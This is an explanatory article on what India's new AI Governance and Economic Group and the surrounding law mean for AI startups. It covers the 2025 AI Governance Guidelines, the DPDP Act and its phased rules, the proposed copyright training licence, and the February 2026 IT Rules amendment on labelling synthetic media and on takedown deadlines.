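# What India's AI Governance and Economic Group means for AI startups

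## Indian AI startups and their rules when AIGEG was formed

The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) is a body of ministers and senior officials that coordinates artificial intelligence policy across India's central government. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, created it on 13 April 2026. Its two-page founding order, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), imposes no new duties on companies. India had no statute devoted to AI at the time. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) saw the group as consistent with the government's preference, at least for now, for coordination without such a statute.

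Thirteen days later the newspaper Mint published an explainer, *As India forms AI policy panel, what it means for startups*. PracticeMock's *Vishleshan for Regulatory Exams 27th April 2026* (2026) summarises the piece for exam candidates and gives its question as whether anything changes for startups now and what they should prepare for. The digest identifies fragmentation as the problem, since at least seven ministries had issued advice touching on AI and nobody had the job of settling conflicts between them. Its example is a healthcare AI startup, which is subject to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act, India's general privacy law), the IT Rules for online platforms, the Clinical Establishments Act and guidelines from the national drug regulator. The digest describes AIGEG's expected role as aligning the ministries and sorting uses of AI into those to deploy, pilot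 or defer. That role does not include fines or licences, which the group has no power to impose.

Startups had no law written for AI, but many older laws applied to them. PracticeMock also places them in a "regulatory vacuum" until April 2026, which its own healthcare example contradicts. The government had notified the rules under the DPDP Act in November 2025, as the law firm Nishith Desai Associates recorded in *Technology Law & Policy 2026* (2026), but PracticeMock treats them as still pending in April 2026.

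### What the startups build and who pays for it

Almost any new Indian technology company could call itself an AI startup. India has around 180,000 startups, and nearly 89% of those launched in the previous year used AI in their products or services, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. The bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a public summary from February, states that nearly 90% of startups use AI in some form. This appears to be a looser version of the same figure, so the narrower one is safer to use. Counts of companies classed as AI startups are much lower. PracticeMock puts the number at over 3,000, while the venture capital firm SenseAI Ventures drew on a little over 1,200 for its 2026 report.

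A founder's legal position depends heavily on whether the company trains its own model or builds a product on another firm's. A company that trains a model from scratch has to gather a very large body of text, images or speech, pay for the computing power to train on it, and account for the copyright and personal data in it. A company that builds on another firm's model typically sends its users' requests to that model, or runs a downloaded copy, and adds its own interface, data and workflow. It inherits any problems with how the supplier trained the model, is bound by the supplier's contract terms, and still has to answer to its own customers when the output is wrong.

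Most Indian AI startups appear to build products on other companies' models. *SenseAI Report 2026 Highlights 1,200+ Indian AI Startups* (Mukesh, 2026) reports that over 75% work on applications. The consultancy Zinnov (2026) found that 72% of the hundred companies it picked as readiest to execute were in the application layer. Neither sample is random, and "application" is only a rough proxy for "uses another company's model", since some application firms also adapt or train small models of their own. Applications also receive around 80% of Indian AI funding, while infrastructure and foundational AI receive roughly 10%, according to SenseAI figures in Outlook Business' *80% of AI funding in India's ecosystem allocated to applications, says report*. The same article puts the infrastructure and foundational AI share in the United States at nearly 85%.

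Investors disagree about whether the focus on applications is a weakness. SenseAI's managing partner, Rahul Agarwala, calls it "a feature, not a bug". Indiaspora's *Top 100 AI Startups Report* (2026) urges investors to fund models and computing power as well, arguing that those who do will earn the lasting returns.

The products are often for sectors that already have a regulator. The Press Information Bureau lists health diagnostic tools, farm advice, chatbots and translation as typical applications. Construction World's *Repository Maps 110+ AI Impact Startups Across India* describes a MeitY collection of 110 startups and non-profits that also covers education, financial inclusion and public services. Voice and local-language products are prominent in the collection.

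Leading startups rely mainly on private capital, and Zinnov's hundred companies have raised more than $2.9 billion. The government's main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of ₹103.72 billion (about $1.2 billion), but *Govt plans mkt platform for AI startups* (Grover and Das, 2026) reported that it had funded only 12 startups by February 2026. The first four were to build Indian foundation models, with support for up to 25% of their computing costs, 40% of it as grants and 60% in exchange for shares. Grants for AI applications are much smaller, typically ₹2.5 million to ₹4 million (roughly $29,000 to $46,000), according to Inc42's *National Startup Day 2026* (2026). A legal duty that takes up one full-time employee could use up a grant of that size, while for most of Zinnov's hundred companies it is a nuisance.

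### Which rules bind

An Act of Parliament binds everyone within its scope once the government brings it into force, and only Parliament can amend it. Acts often leave the working detail to rules, which the Act empowers the government to write and notify. These rules are as binding as the Act if they stay within that power. The DPDP Act, for example, depended on its rules to become operational. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, and the rules came more than two years later. The government can also change rules much faster than Parliament can amend an Act, because it does not need a new vote in Parliament first.

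Regulators issue directions under powers that an Act gives them. Some apply across industries, such as the 2022 directions of CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, which require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. Others apply to one sector, such as those of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) for banks and lenders. A document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. The RBI's Digital Lending Guidelines of 2022 set requirements for lenders despite the name. The August 2025 report of the RBI's committee on responsible AI recommends board-approved AI policies and tiered incident reporting, but it is advice to the RBI and binds no one until the RBI acts on it.

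Founders have most reason to be unsure about ministry advisories, which are notices setting out how officials expect companies to behave. An advisory does not by itself create a legal duty. But MeitY's advisories on AI went to intermediaries, meaning services that store or transmit information for others. An intermediary keeps its safe harbour (its protection from liability for what users post) only if it shows due diligence under the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act). Ignoring an advisory might count against it in court, and few companies would want to take that risk. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, a law firm's guide, uses both binding and non-binding language for the advisories, saying they "mandated" that platforms permit no bias or threat to elections and "advised" them to label unreliable output.

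On 20 February 2026, amended IT Rules turned the advice on labelling AI-generated content, embedding identifiers and using automated tools into binding requirements. On 30 March, MeitY released a draft amendment that would require intermediaries to follow its advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk losing their safe harbour. A revised draft came out on 21 April, five days before Mint's explainer. According to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), the ministry would have to put each advisory in writing and state its legal basis and whom it covers. This would limit MeitY's power, but the draft would still let it create something close to a rule without amending the IT Rules.

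A startup that only sells credit-scoring software to a bank may not be an intermediary, in which case these advisories would not apply to it, but its contracts still would. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, identifies software licences, service agreements and data processing agreements under the Indian Contract Act, 1872, as governing much of what AI companies do. Typical disputes concern accuracy and liability, and generative AI adds disputes over ownership, confidentiality and training data. These terms may well constrain a small company building on another firm's model before any regulator does.

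Voluntary guidelines carry no penalty for a company that ignores them. The most important are MeitY's own.

### The India AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY released MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them after an earlier draft had drawn more than 2,500 submissions. It took its seven principles, or "sutras", from the RBI's committee on AI and widened them from finance to every sector:

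- Trust is the Foundation: without trust in the technology, the companies and their supervisors, AI will not deliver its benefits at scale.
- People First: humans should, as far as possible, keep final control over AI systems.
- Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
- Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, above all against marginalised communities.
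- Accountability: developers and deployers stay visible, and responsibility depends on function, risk and due diligence.
- Understandable by Design: users and regulators get an explanation of how a system works and what to expect from it, where that is technically feasible.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems detect anomalies and give early warning, and developers favour smaller models that use fewer resources.

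Startups tend to like the principle of Innovation over Restraint, but it is weaker than it sounds. It favours innovation only when other things are equal, so it doesn't settle whether to launch faster when that would make the product less fair.

The committee's main legal conclusion was that India did not need a separate AI law, given the risks as it then assessed them, because existing laws already covered many of the harms. (The government has since moved towards a law. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on 8 October 2026, due within a month, and that it was late in early December.) An annexure matches harms to statutes. It lists the Consumer Protection Act, 2019 for a misleading advertisement about an AI service. For a recruitment tool that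 discriminates, it lists four statutes, on disability, transgender persons, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Tribes. None of the four is a general rule on fair hiring, so a startup selling such a tool has to work out its duties from several laws.

MeitY's committee also conceded that there were gaps in the law. For instance, it wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because a model that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. It also found the IT Act unclear about the roles of different parties in AI. The Act defines intermediaries broadly enough to include cyber cafes, but its legal immunity doesn't seem to cover many systems that generate content themselves. The committee asked for clear definitions of developer, deployer and user, but did not supply them, even in its 28-entry glossary.

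The committee favoured graded liability, in which a company's responsibility depends on its function, the risk it could anticipate and the care it took. If a hospital tool misread a scan, for example, a court or regulator would look separately at the company that trained the model, the startup that adapted it and the hospital that relied on it. The committee set no tiers or thresholds, and listed "clear liability regimes" as a short-term task. It noted a proposal from the RBI's committee to tolerate a first or one-off failure, but added that the rule of law was paramount. In April 2026 graded liability was still a recommendation to the government, so a startup facing a claim could not use it as a defence. Consumer law, contract and ordinary negligence still applied.

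Part 4 of the Guidelines sets out what companies should do. They should obey Indian law and be able to show it when a regulator asks, which was hardly optional before. Beyond that, the committee asks them to:

- adopt voluntary codes and standards on matters such as privacy, security and fairness;
- set up a channel for complaints about AI-related harm and resolve them within a reasonable time;
- publish transparency reports on the risk of harm in India, with sensitive material going to regulators in confidence;
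- explore technical aids such as automated bias detection and tools that make a model unlearn data.

The committee wanted these requests to be proportionate, but even a company with a low-risk product may be asked to publish transparency reports and run a complaints channel, probably the two most expensive requests for a small company. In return, the committee suggested incentives, including access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity), government certification and free toolkits. It told regulators to avoid licensing and mandatory approvals unless necessary.

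The requests may not stay voluntary. The committee expected some to become mandatory as the industry matured, and said that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within 9 to 12 months, which would have meant August to November 2026. In the same document, its recommendation on complaints channels begins with the word "mandate".

A master circular was supposed to give founders all the applicable law in one place, but the government's February 2026 summary still listed it as a short-term task. The table below draws mainly on the Guidelines' annexures, which are only illustrative.

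| Body of law | Kind of instrument | When it applies to a startup |
|---|---|---|
| DPDP Act, 2023, and its 2025 rules | Act and rules | It handles personal data, including to train a model |
| IT Act, 2000, and IT Rules, 2021 | Act and rules | It carries users' content or offers tools that make AI-generated content |
| CERT-In directions, 2022 | Directions under the IT Act | It suffers a cybersecurity incident, and must keep logs at all times |
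| Copyright Act, 1957 | Act | It trains on protected works or its output reproduces them |
| Consumer Protection Act, 2019 | Act | It overstates what a product can do or provides a deficient service |
| Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023 | Act (the criminal code) | Someone uses AI for impersonation, forgery, obscenity or defamation |
| Laws against discrimination | Several Acts | Its software screens or ranks job applicants |
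| Indian Contract Act, 1872, and negligence | Act and case law | It buys a model, sells a service or causes harm through carelessness |
| Sector rules from the RBI and other regulators | Directions, plus some non-binding guidance | It works in finance, insurance, health or telecoms |
| India AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Voluntary guidelines | It develops or deploys any AI system in India |

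## Training data: privacy law and copyright

Two laws in that table largely determine what data a startup may use to train a model. The DPDP Act covers information about people, and the Copyright Act, 1957 covers text, images, music and other works that somebody owns. As of December 2026, most of the DPDP Act is not due to take effect until 13 May 2027, and the government has not decided whether AI companies must pay for the copyrighted works they train on.

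### What the DPDP Act requires

A startup first has to work out whether it holds personal data. India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* defines this as data about an individual who is identifiable by it or in relation to it, and covers only data in digital form. A name or phone number qualifies. A chat that mentions a village, an employer and an illness can qualify too, because a reader might work out who wrote it. The Act has no special category for sensitive data, so the same basic duties apply to a medical history and a delivery address. A company incorporated abroad, for example in Singapore, also has these duties if it processes personal data in order to offer goods or services in India.

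The next step is to find out who is responsible. A data fiduciary is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A data processor handles the data on the fiduciary's behalf. If a bank hires a startup to run its customer-service chatbot, and the startup uses the chats only to answer the bank's customers, the bank is the fiduciary and the startup is its processor. If the startup also uses those chats to train its own model, which it sells to other banks, it has chosen a purpose of its own and probably becomes a fiduciary for that use.

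The DPDP Act places nearly all its duties on the fiduciary, regardless of the contract. The bank therefore remains responsible for what the startup does as its processor, and has a strong reason to write the same duties into the startup's contract. Many startups that sell to businesses will first encounter the Act as a clause in a customer's agreement.

A fiduciary may process personal data only with the person's consent or for one of a short list of "legitimate uses". Most of the list concerns the state, court orders, medical emergencies, disasters and employment. The item most relevant to startups covers data that a person volunteers for a stated purpose without objecting to its use. In the Act's example, a pharmacy customer gives her number and asks for a receipt by text message. Similarly, someone who types a question into a chatbot provides data to get an answer, which would be hard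 to interpret as permission to train a model. The Act has no equivalent of the "legitimate interests" ground in European privacy law, which some AI companies use to justify training without consent.

Training on users' data will therefore usually need its own consent. MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) require a notice that can be understood on its own, so a paragraph deep in the terms of service is not enough. The notice must itemise the data, state the specific purpose ("to improve our services" is probably too vague) and link to where users can withdraw consent, exercise their rights or complain. Users must be able to read it in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution.

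Consent also covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. In the Act's example, a telemedicine app asks for a user's phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app can provide telemedicine without them. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. In a dispute, the fiduciary has to prove that it gave notice and obtained consent, so a startup needs a record of which user saw which notice.

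Chats that a startup collected before the Act takes effect are a partial exception. If users had already consented to training, the startup may keep training on their chats until they withdraw consent, provided it sends them a proper notice as soon as reasonably practicable. The exception does not cover chats from users who never agreed to training.

MeitY's rules require fiduciaries, at a minimum, to take security measures such as encryption or masking, access controls, logs that would reveal an intruder, backups, and security terms in contracts with processors. They must keep the logs for a year. After any breach, however small, a fiduciary must tell every affected person without delay, alert the Data Protection Board (the regulator that the Act creates), and send the Board a fuller report within 72 hours. The six-hour deadline for reports to CERT-In still applies separately.

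The Act's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure that compromises confidentiality, so a chatbot that repeats one customer's phone number to another could trigger all of these reports. A fiduciary that uses personal data to make a decision about someone must also ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent, which matters for startups in lending or recruitment.

Fiduciaries must erase data when the person withdraws consent or the purpose has ended, unless another law requires them to keep it. But MeitY's rules require them to keep personal data and processing logs for at least one year after processing, mainly so that the government can request them. In the ministry's example, a customer buys an e-book and then deletes her account, and the platform must keep her order details for the rest of that year. A startup that promises instant deletion may therefore be promising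 to break the law.

The rules on children cover anyone under 18. A fiduciary needs verifiable consent from a parent, which means checking that the supposed parent is an identifiable adult. It may not track children, monitor their behaviour or target advertising at them. Adapting a tutoring app to each pupil's mistakes could count as behavioural monitoring. MeitY exempts educational institutions that track pupils for their own educational activities, but a startup that sells an app directly to families may not count as one.

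The largest penalty, for inadequate security, is up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion, or about $29 million). Failing to report a data breach and breaking the rules on children each carry up to ₹200 crore. "Significant" data fiduciaries, which the government can designate for reasons such as the volume and sensitivity of their data, face up to ₹150 crore if they fail to meet their extra duties on audits and impact assessments. Most other violations, such as training without valid consent, carry up to ₹50 crore (about $5.8 million).

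These maximum fines are the same for companies of every size, and ₹50 crore would put most startups out of business. In practice, small companies should face much smaller fines, because the Act allows a fine only for a significant breach and the Board must consider whether the fine is proportionate and how it is likely to affect the company. Losing access to users may be a bigger worry for a growing company, since the Board can advise the government to block public access to a company's service after fining it at least twice.

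### What is in force

MeitY issued the rules on 13 November 2025, and they take effect in three stages. The table combines the start dates from MeitY's gazette text and the official copy of the Act.

| Start date | Rules | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | 1, 2 and 17 to 21 | Definitions, and the appointment and procedures of the Data Protection Board |
| 13 November 2026 | 4 | Registration of consent managers |
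| 13 May 2027 | 3, 5 to 16, 22 and 23 | Notice, security, breach reports, erasure, children's data, research exemption, appeals and government requests for information |

Some sources give dates a day later. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, in *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* (2025), counts from 14 November 2025, which it gives as the gazette's publication date. The Press Information Bureau also uses that date. A startup that works to the earlier date will be on time under either count.

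In April 2026, the only DPDP rules in force were the definitions and the provisions for setting up the Board. Almost none of the rules yet applied to startups, which did not have to issue a DPDP notice or report a breach to the Board. PracticeMock's digest incorrectly described the rules as pending.

Older privacy law still fills some of the gap. Section 43A of the IT Act makes a company liable to pay compensation if its negligent security for sensitive personal data, such as health or financial details, causes someone a loss. Rules made under that section in 2011 require consent to collect such data. The DPDP Act will repeal section 43A in its last stage, in May 2027, when its penalties take effect. Those penalties go to the government, so they won't replace the compensation that victims can claim under section 43A.

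By December 2026 only one more part of the law had taken effect, the part covering consent managers. These are companies through which a person can give, review and withdraw consent across many services. They have been able to apply for registration since 13 November, according to *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026). The IT ministry's secretary opened an online portal for them, and applicants need a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (about $230,000), according to *Personal data protection* (IANS, 2026). This creates an opportunity for a few startups and places no new obligations on the others.

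The applications go to the Data Protection Board, which had no chairperson or members as of 14 November 2026. MeitY had invited candidates for chairperson and four members on 6 May but had not finalised the appointments, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). If the seats are still empty in May 2027, startups will have binding duties but no working regulator to enforce or interpret them.

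The timetable seems to have held. In December 2025 the government made a minor correction to the wording of the start dates, according to *Rule 1. Short title and commencement*, an annotated copy by the business-services firm MYND Integrated Solutions. In 2026 it issued an order to remove difficulties in applying the Act, which clarifies data audits and consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). In September the lawyer Bhumi Sharma still gave 13 May 2027 as the start date for the main duties in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. The Supreme Court could still overturn parts of the Act. News publishers challenged it in October over its effect on journalism, though the IT minister denies that it curbs press freedom, according to Business Standard's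 *DPDP Act does not curb press freedom, Constitution protects it* (2026).

### Public data and the startup exemption

Two provisions could spare AI startups much of this work. The first excludes from the Act personal data that someone has made public herself, or that another person has published under a legal duty. The Act gives the example of a blogger who puts her own details on social media. As far as privacy law goes, a startup will be able to train on her post without giving notice, asking for consent or offering deletion. European privacy law has no such general exclusion.

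However, the exclusion depends on who published the data, so it does not cover a newspaper's report about a private person, a photo that a friend uploaded or a leaked customer database. An automated scraper usually cannot tell these apart from what people have posted about themselves. The Act also leaves open whether the exclusion still applies if the blogger later deletes her post. A startup could argue that it does because she made the data public, and she could reply that the data is no longer public. No Indian regulator has yet been in a position to decide the question.

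A startup might also try the exemption for research and statistics. This covers processing necessary for research, provided nobody uses the data to make a decision about a specific person and the processing meets MeitY's standards, such as those on security and data minimisation. The text does not limit research to universities or non-commercial work. But a company that trains a model to sell it would be relying on a broad reading of "research", and would be unwise to build its business on it.

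The other provision lets the government exempt startups from some duties, having regard to how much personal data they process and of what kind. Only companies and partnerships that the government recognises as startups can qualify under that label, although the power extends to other fiduciaries too. The Act lists what the government can waive:

- giving notice before asking for consent;
- ensuring that data is accurate when using it for decisions or sharing it with another fiduciary;
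- erasing data unprompted once consent or the purpose has ended;
- the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries;
- giving people a summary of their data and of who has received it.

The exemption would save less work than it appears to. An exempt startup would still need consent, and because consent has to be informed, it would have to tell users much of what a notice contains. It would also still have to secure data, report breaches, follow the rules on children and delete data when a user asks. All the largest penalties would remain except the one for significant data fiduciaries.

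The government appears not to have exempted any startups yet, and the section that contains the power does not start until 13 May 2027, according to MYND Integrated Solutions' *Section 17*. A separate power, which would let the government switch off any provision for a class of fiduciaries for a limited period, starts on the same day. When the rules came out, MeitY promised startups and smaller enterprises a "facilitative compliance regime", but this is not an exemption. A founder planning for May 2027 should assume that the full set of duties will apply.

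### An example: scraped pages and customers' chats

A startup whose app helps people with health insurance claims might fine-tune an open model in June 2027, which means training it further on a smaller collection of examples so that it does one job better. The collection would include pages scraped from the web and chats from the startup's own users. The startup would be the data fiduciary for both because it chose the purpose.

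| Training material | Does the DPDP Act apply? | What the startup has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A woman's public blog post about her own claim | No, she published it herself | Nothing under this Act |
| A register of hospitals' named owners that the law requires an official to publish | No | Nothing under this Act |
| A forum post in which a patient names his doctor | Yes, for the doctor's data | Remove the name, obtain consent or rely on the research exemption |
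| A user's chat about her claim | Yes | Give notice, get consent for training, secure the chat, report breaches and handle deletion |
| Her mother's diagnosis, mentioned in that chat | Yes, if the mother is identifiable | Remove it, because the daughter's consent does not obviously cover her mother |
| A chat with a 16-year-old | Yes | Get a parent's verifiable consent, or leave the chat out |

The scraped pages carry fewer legal duties than the chats, but it is harder to tell which ones apply. The startup knows who wrote each chat and can ask for consent, but it has no practical way to contact everyone mentioned in a forum post. Removing names, phone numbers and similar details from both collections before training is sensible, although automated tools will miss some.

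Suppose the woman who wrote the chat withdraws her consent and asks the startup to delete her data. The startup can find the chat in its database, its backups and its training files. It has to stop using the chat within a reasonable time and erase it once the one-year retention period is over. Training almost certainly counts as processing, so under a literal reading of the rules, that year restarts on the date of the training.

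Deleting this woman's data from the model is harder. For each example, fine-tuning measures how far the model's prediction was from the text and slightly adjusts a very large number of internal values, called weights, to reduce the error. Every chat changes many of the same weights, so there is no entry for her that an engineer could find and delete. Yet the model may have memorised part of what she wrote, particularly if it was unusual or appeared several times, and a suitable prompt might make the model reproduce it.

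The startup has three options, and none is very good:

- It can retrain from the original open model without her chat. This removes her data properly, and may be affordable for a small fine-tuned model. Doing it for every request would not be, so a startup would have to save up requests and retrain every few months.
- It can use "unlearning" methods, which adjust the trained model to weaken the influence of particular examples. These are cheaper, but it is difficult to prove that the data has gone.
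- It can filter the app's output so that her details do not appear. This reduces the harm without erasing anything.

The Act does not settle whether the startup has to do any of them. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the startup could argue that the training was lawful and that it can keep the model. But the Act also counts storage as processing. If the model can reproduce her details, a regulator could reasonably find that the startup is still storing them. The startup's case for keeping the model looks stronger if nobody can extract anything about her from it, which is another reason to strip personal details before training.

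On the text of the Act, the doctor in the forum post cannot demand that the startup erase his data, because the right to erasure applies only to data that a person earlier volunteered or agreed to have used, and he did neither. He could complain that the startup had no lawful ground for using his data.

### Copyright and the proposed training licence

Privacy duties don't apply to the blog post in the example, but its author still owns the copyright. Training involves making copies, which generally requires permission under Indian law. The Copyright Act allows copying without permission for some purposes, such as private research, criticism and reporting current events, but has no express exception for training a commercial model. AI companies argue that training should not infringe because a model learns patterns from works and does not reproduce them. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in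 the Delhi High Court in November 2024, which brought the question before the court.

The government took up the same question in April 2025. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which is responsible for copyright, set up a committee on generative AI and published the first of two planned working papers in December 2025. The paper proposed a mandatory licence under which AI developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed. They would not need the owner's permission, and the owner could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties once they earned money from the model.

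A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a share of revenue. One central body, made up of organisations that represent rights holders, would collect and distribute the money. The working paper did not fix a rate. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a startup with annual revenue of ₹50 million would owe ₹500,000 a year (about $5,800), even if it made no profit.

The committee rejected letting developers train on creators' work for free because creators would get nothing. It also doubted that an opt-out would protect small creators, who may not know it exists or be able to check whether developers respect it. Individual deals would favour large companies, which can afford to negotiate with thousands of copyright owners. A single payment was supposed to spare startups those negotiations.

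Nasscom, India's technology industry association, sat on the committee and dissented. It wanted an exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of works) that let copyright owners opt out. A levy on revenue is hardest on companies with thin margins. Competitors in Singapore and Japan can already train under broad copyright exceptions. A startup that builds on another company's model might also pay the levy twice, once through its supplier's prices and once for its own fine-tuning.

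Rights holders object because the proposal would take away their power to refuse the use of their work for training, and with it most of their bargaining power. A newspaper with a valuable archive might get much more from a private deal than from a standard formula, and an author who does not want a model trained on her novels at any price could not stop it. Dividing the money fairly would also be difficult, since it is hard to measure how much one work contributed to a model.

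The licence would probably be better than the current position for a young startup that trains on copyrighted text, because the startup would have a clear right to train and would owe nothing until it had revenue. This depends on the rate being low. The case for the licence is weaker for a startup that uses little copyrighted material but pays on all its revenue.

None of this is law, and the process has stalled. The committee told its members that the second paper would follow in two months, and the government had said it would be out by February 2026. Nobody had prepared it by early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The paper was meant to cover whether AI-generated work can be copyrighted and who would own the copyright, so a startup that sells generated text or designs cannot be sure that its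 clients will own what they pay for.

Until Parliament or the courts settle these questions, a startup has to manage the risk itself. It can ask its model supplier to cover the cost of copyright claims, keep a record of where its training data came from, and prefer data it has licensed or obtained through government schemes. If it relies on scraped pages, it cannot buy a licence that covers them all or safely count on an exception.

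## Rules for deepfakes and other AI-generated content

The *Information Technology Act 2000* (2000) does not ban making deepfakes, although summaries of Mint's explainer cite sections 66C and 66D as such a ban. Parliament added both sections in 2008, years before deepfakes existed, and they punish dishonest uses of a computer whatever the technology.

Section 66C applies to someone who "fraudulently or dishonestly" uses another person's electronic signature, password or other unique identification feature. A cloned voice might count as such a feature if a fraudster used it to get past a bank's voice check. Section 66D covers cheating by impersonation through a computer or communication device. It applies to a man who clones a woman's voice and tricks her son into sending him money, but not to a comedian who clones the same voice for a sketch.

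Sections 67 and 67A concern publishing and transmitting, so they do not cover a sexual deepfake of an adult that its maker never shares. Section 67B, however, forbids creating sexual images of children as well as sharing them.

| Section | What it forbids | Is making a deepfake enough to break it? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66C | Dishonest use of someone's signature, password or other unique identifier | No | 3 years |
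| 66D | Cheating by impersonation through a computer or phone | No | 3 years |
| 67 | Publishing or transmitting obscene material | No | 3 years, or 5 for a repeat offence |
| 67A | Publishing or transmitting sexually explicit material | No | 5 years, or 7 for a repeat offence |
| 67B | Creating, sharing, collecting or seeking sexual material that depicts children | Yes, if it depicts a child in this way | 5 years, or 7 for a repeat offence |

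These offences apply mainly to the person who misuses a tool. The company that supplied it would normally be liable only if it knowingly helped. If the company itself commits an offence, section 85 also makes the people running it liable, unless they can show that they did not know about the offence or took due care.

### How safe harbour works

To qualify for safe harbour, a company must first be an intermediary. The IT Act's definition covers services that store or transmit other people's information, and anyone who provides a service related to that information. The test applies to each record separately, so a photo-sharing app is an intermediary for its users' photos but not for its own advertisements.

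Section 79 then sets conditions. The company must either only give access to a system that carries other people's information, or leave it to users to start a transmission, choose its recipients and decide its contents. It must carry out due diligence, which includes following the IT Rules, and must not have helped or induced the unlawful act. It must also remove unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it, which since a 2015 Supreme Court judgment has meant a court order or a government notice.

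A company that fails any of these conditions loses its immunity for the content in question. India Briefing's *Deepfake, Content Labeling & Safe Harbor Risks for Global Platforms* correctly lists sections 66C to 67B among the criminal provisions a platform could then face, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the offence, including any dishonesty it requires. Losing immunity probably matters more in civil claims, such as those for defamation or copyright infringement, where a company has a harder time arguing that it meant no harm.

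A company that offers a generation tool but hosts no content fits this scheme badly. The user supplies the prompt, but the company's model produces the image or recording, so it is hard to argue that the company left the content alone. In *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, an analysis for the intellectual property blog SpicyIP, law student Nanda (2026) points out that the Act treats an intermediary as a passive conduit. He also doubts that a generative model fits the Act's idea of a "computer resource", because its output is not predictable like that of ordinary software.

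MeitY's rules nevertheless treat companies that offer such tools as intermediaries and give them duties. A startup could argue in court that it is not an intermediary, so the rules do not bind it. But if it won, it could not claim safe harbour and would be responsible for its output under ordinary law. Following the rules is safer, though section 79 may not protect a startup that does so.

### The February 2026 amendment

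On 10 February 2026, MeitY notified an amendment that made its March 2024 advice on labelling binding. The amendment took effect ten days later, which gave companies little time to prepare.

The amendment applies to "synthetically generated information". According to *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), by the law firm JSA, this means audio, images or video that someone has created or altered with a computer so that it looks or sounds real. It must also portray a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one. The definition covers a fake photograph of a riot but not a cartoon. It also excludes a realistic picture of a mango, because that shows no person or event.

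The definition covers only audio and visual material, so a text chatbot does not have to label its answers under these rules. The law firm Freshfields also notes that AI-written text is excluded, but JSA sees a possible exception for text that amounts to a false document.

MeitY added three exclusions after companies objected that its October 2025 draft was too broad:

- routine, good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not change the meaning;
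- good-faith preparation of documents, teaching materials, research and illustrative content, unless the result is a false document;
- use of software only to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, without generating or manipulating any material part of the content.

Indian voice startups will have trouble with the third exclusion. MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, lists translations as outside the definition and voice cloning as inside it. Software that dubs a teacher's lecture into Tamil in her own voice both translates and clones a voice. The dubbed audio is new and a material part of the lecture, so a cautious startup would label it. It is also unclear whether a realistic stock voice that belongs to nobody "portrays" an individual, which matters to the many companies selling automated phone agents.

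A company whose tool can create or spread this material has to use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to block sexual or privacy-invading content, including child abuse material; false documents and electronic records; content related to making or obtaining explosives or weapons; and depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. Freshfields considers the meaning of "reasonable and appropriate" an open question. Nanda objects that the rules do not define a "false" document and that the test for deception requires no proof of harm, so it could catch satire. His concern is fair for automated filters, which are poor at recognising jokes, particularly across India's many languages.

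Everything else within the definition needs a label. A visual label must be prominent and easy to notice, while audio needs a spoken disclosure at the start. MeitY dropped its earlier proposal that labels cover at least 10% of the picture or running time. The company must also, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata (information stored inside the file) or another marker of origin, with a unique identifier for the tool that made the content. It may not let users remove the label or any of these markers. In its published answers, MeitY rules out "remove watermark" and "export without metadata" options, which some companies might otherwise have sold as premium features.

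Companies must remind users of their terms, and of the consequences of breaking them, at least every three months, up from once a year. Those offering generation tools must add a warning about the penalties for misuse. A startup that copied its warning from the original notification should check it, because MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) of 26 February replaced mistaken references to the code of criminal procedure with references to the criminal code.

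The warning must also explain that the company may disclose an offending user's identity to the victim. Nanda objects that no judge or official has to approve the disclosure and that people could use it to harass others. The rule permits disclosure only "in accordance with applicable law", so a startup would be wise to ask a lawyer before handing over a name.

The shorter deadlines apply to all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it.

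| What the company receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images of the person affected | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A complaint seeking removal of other content that the rules prohibit | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

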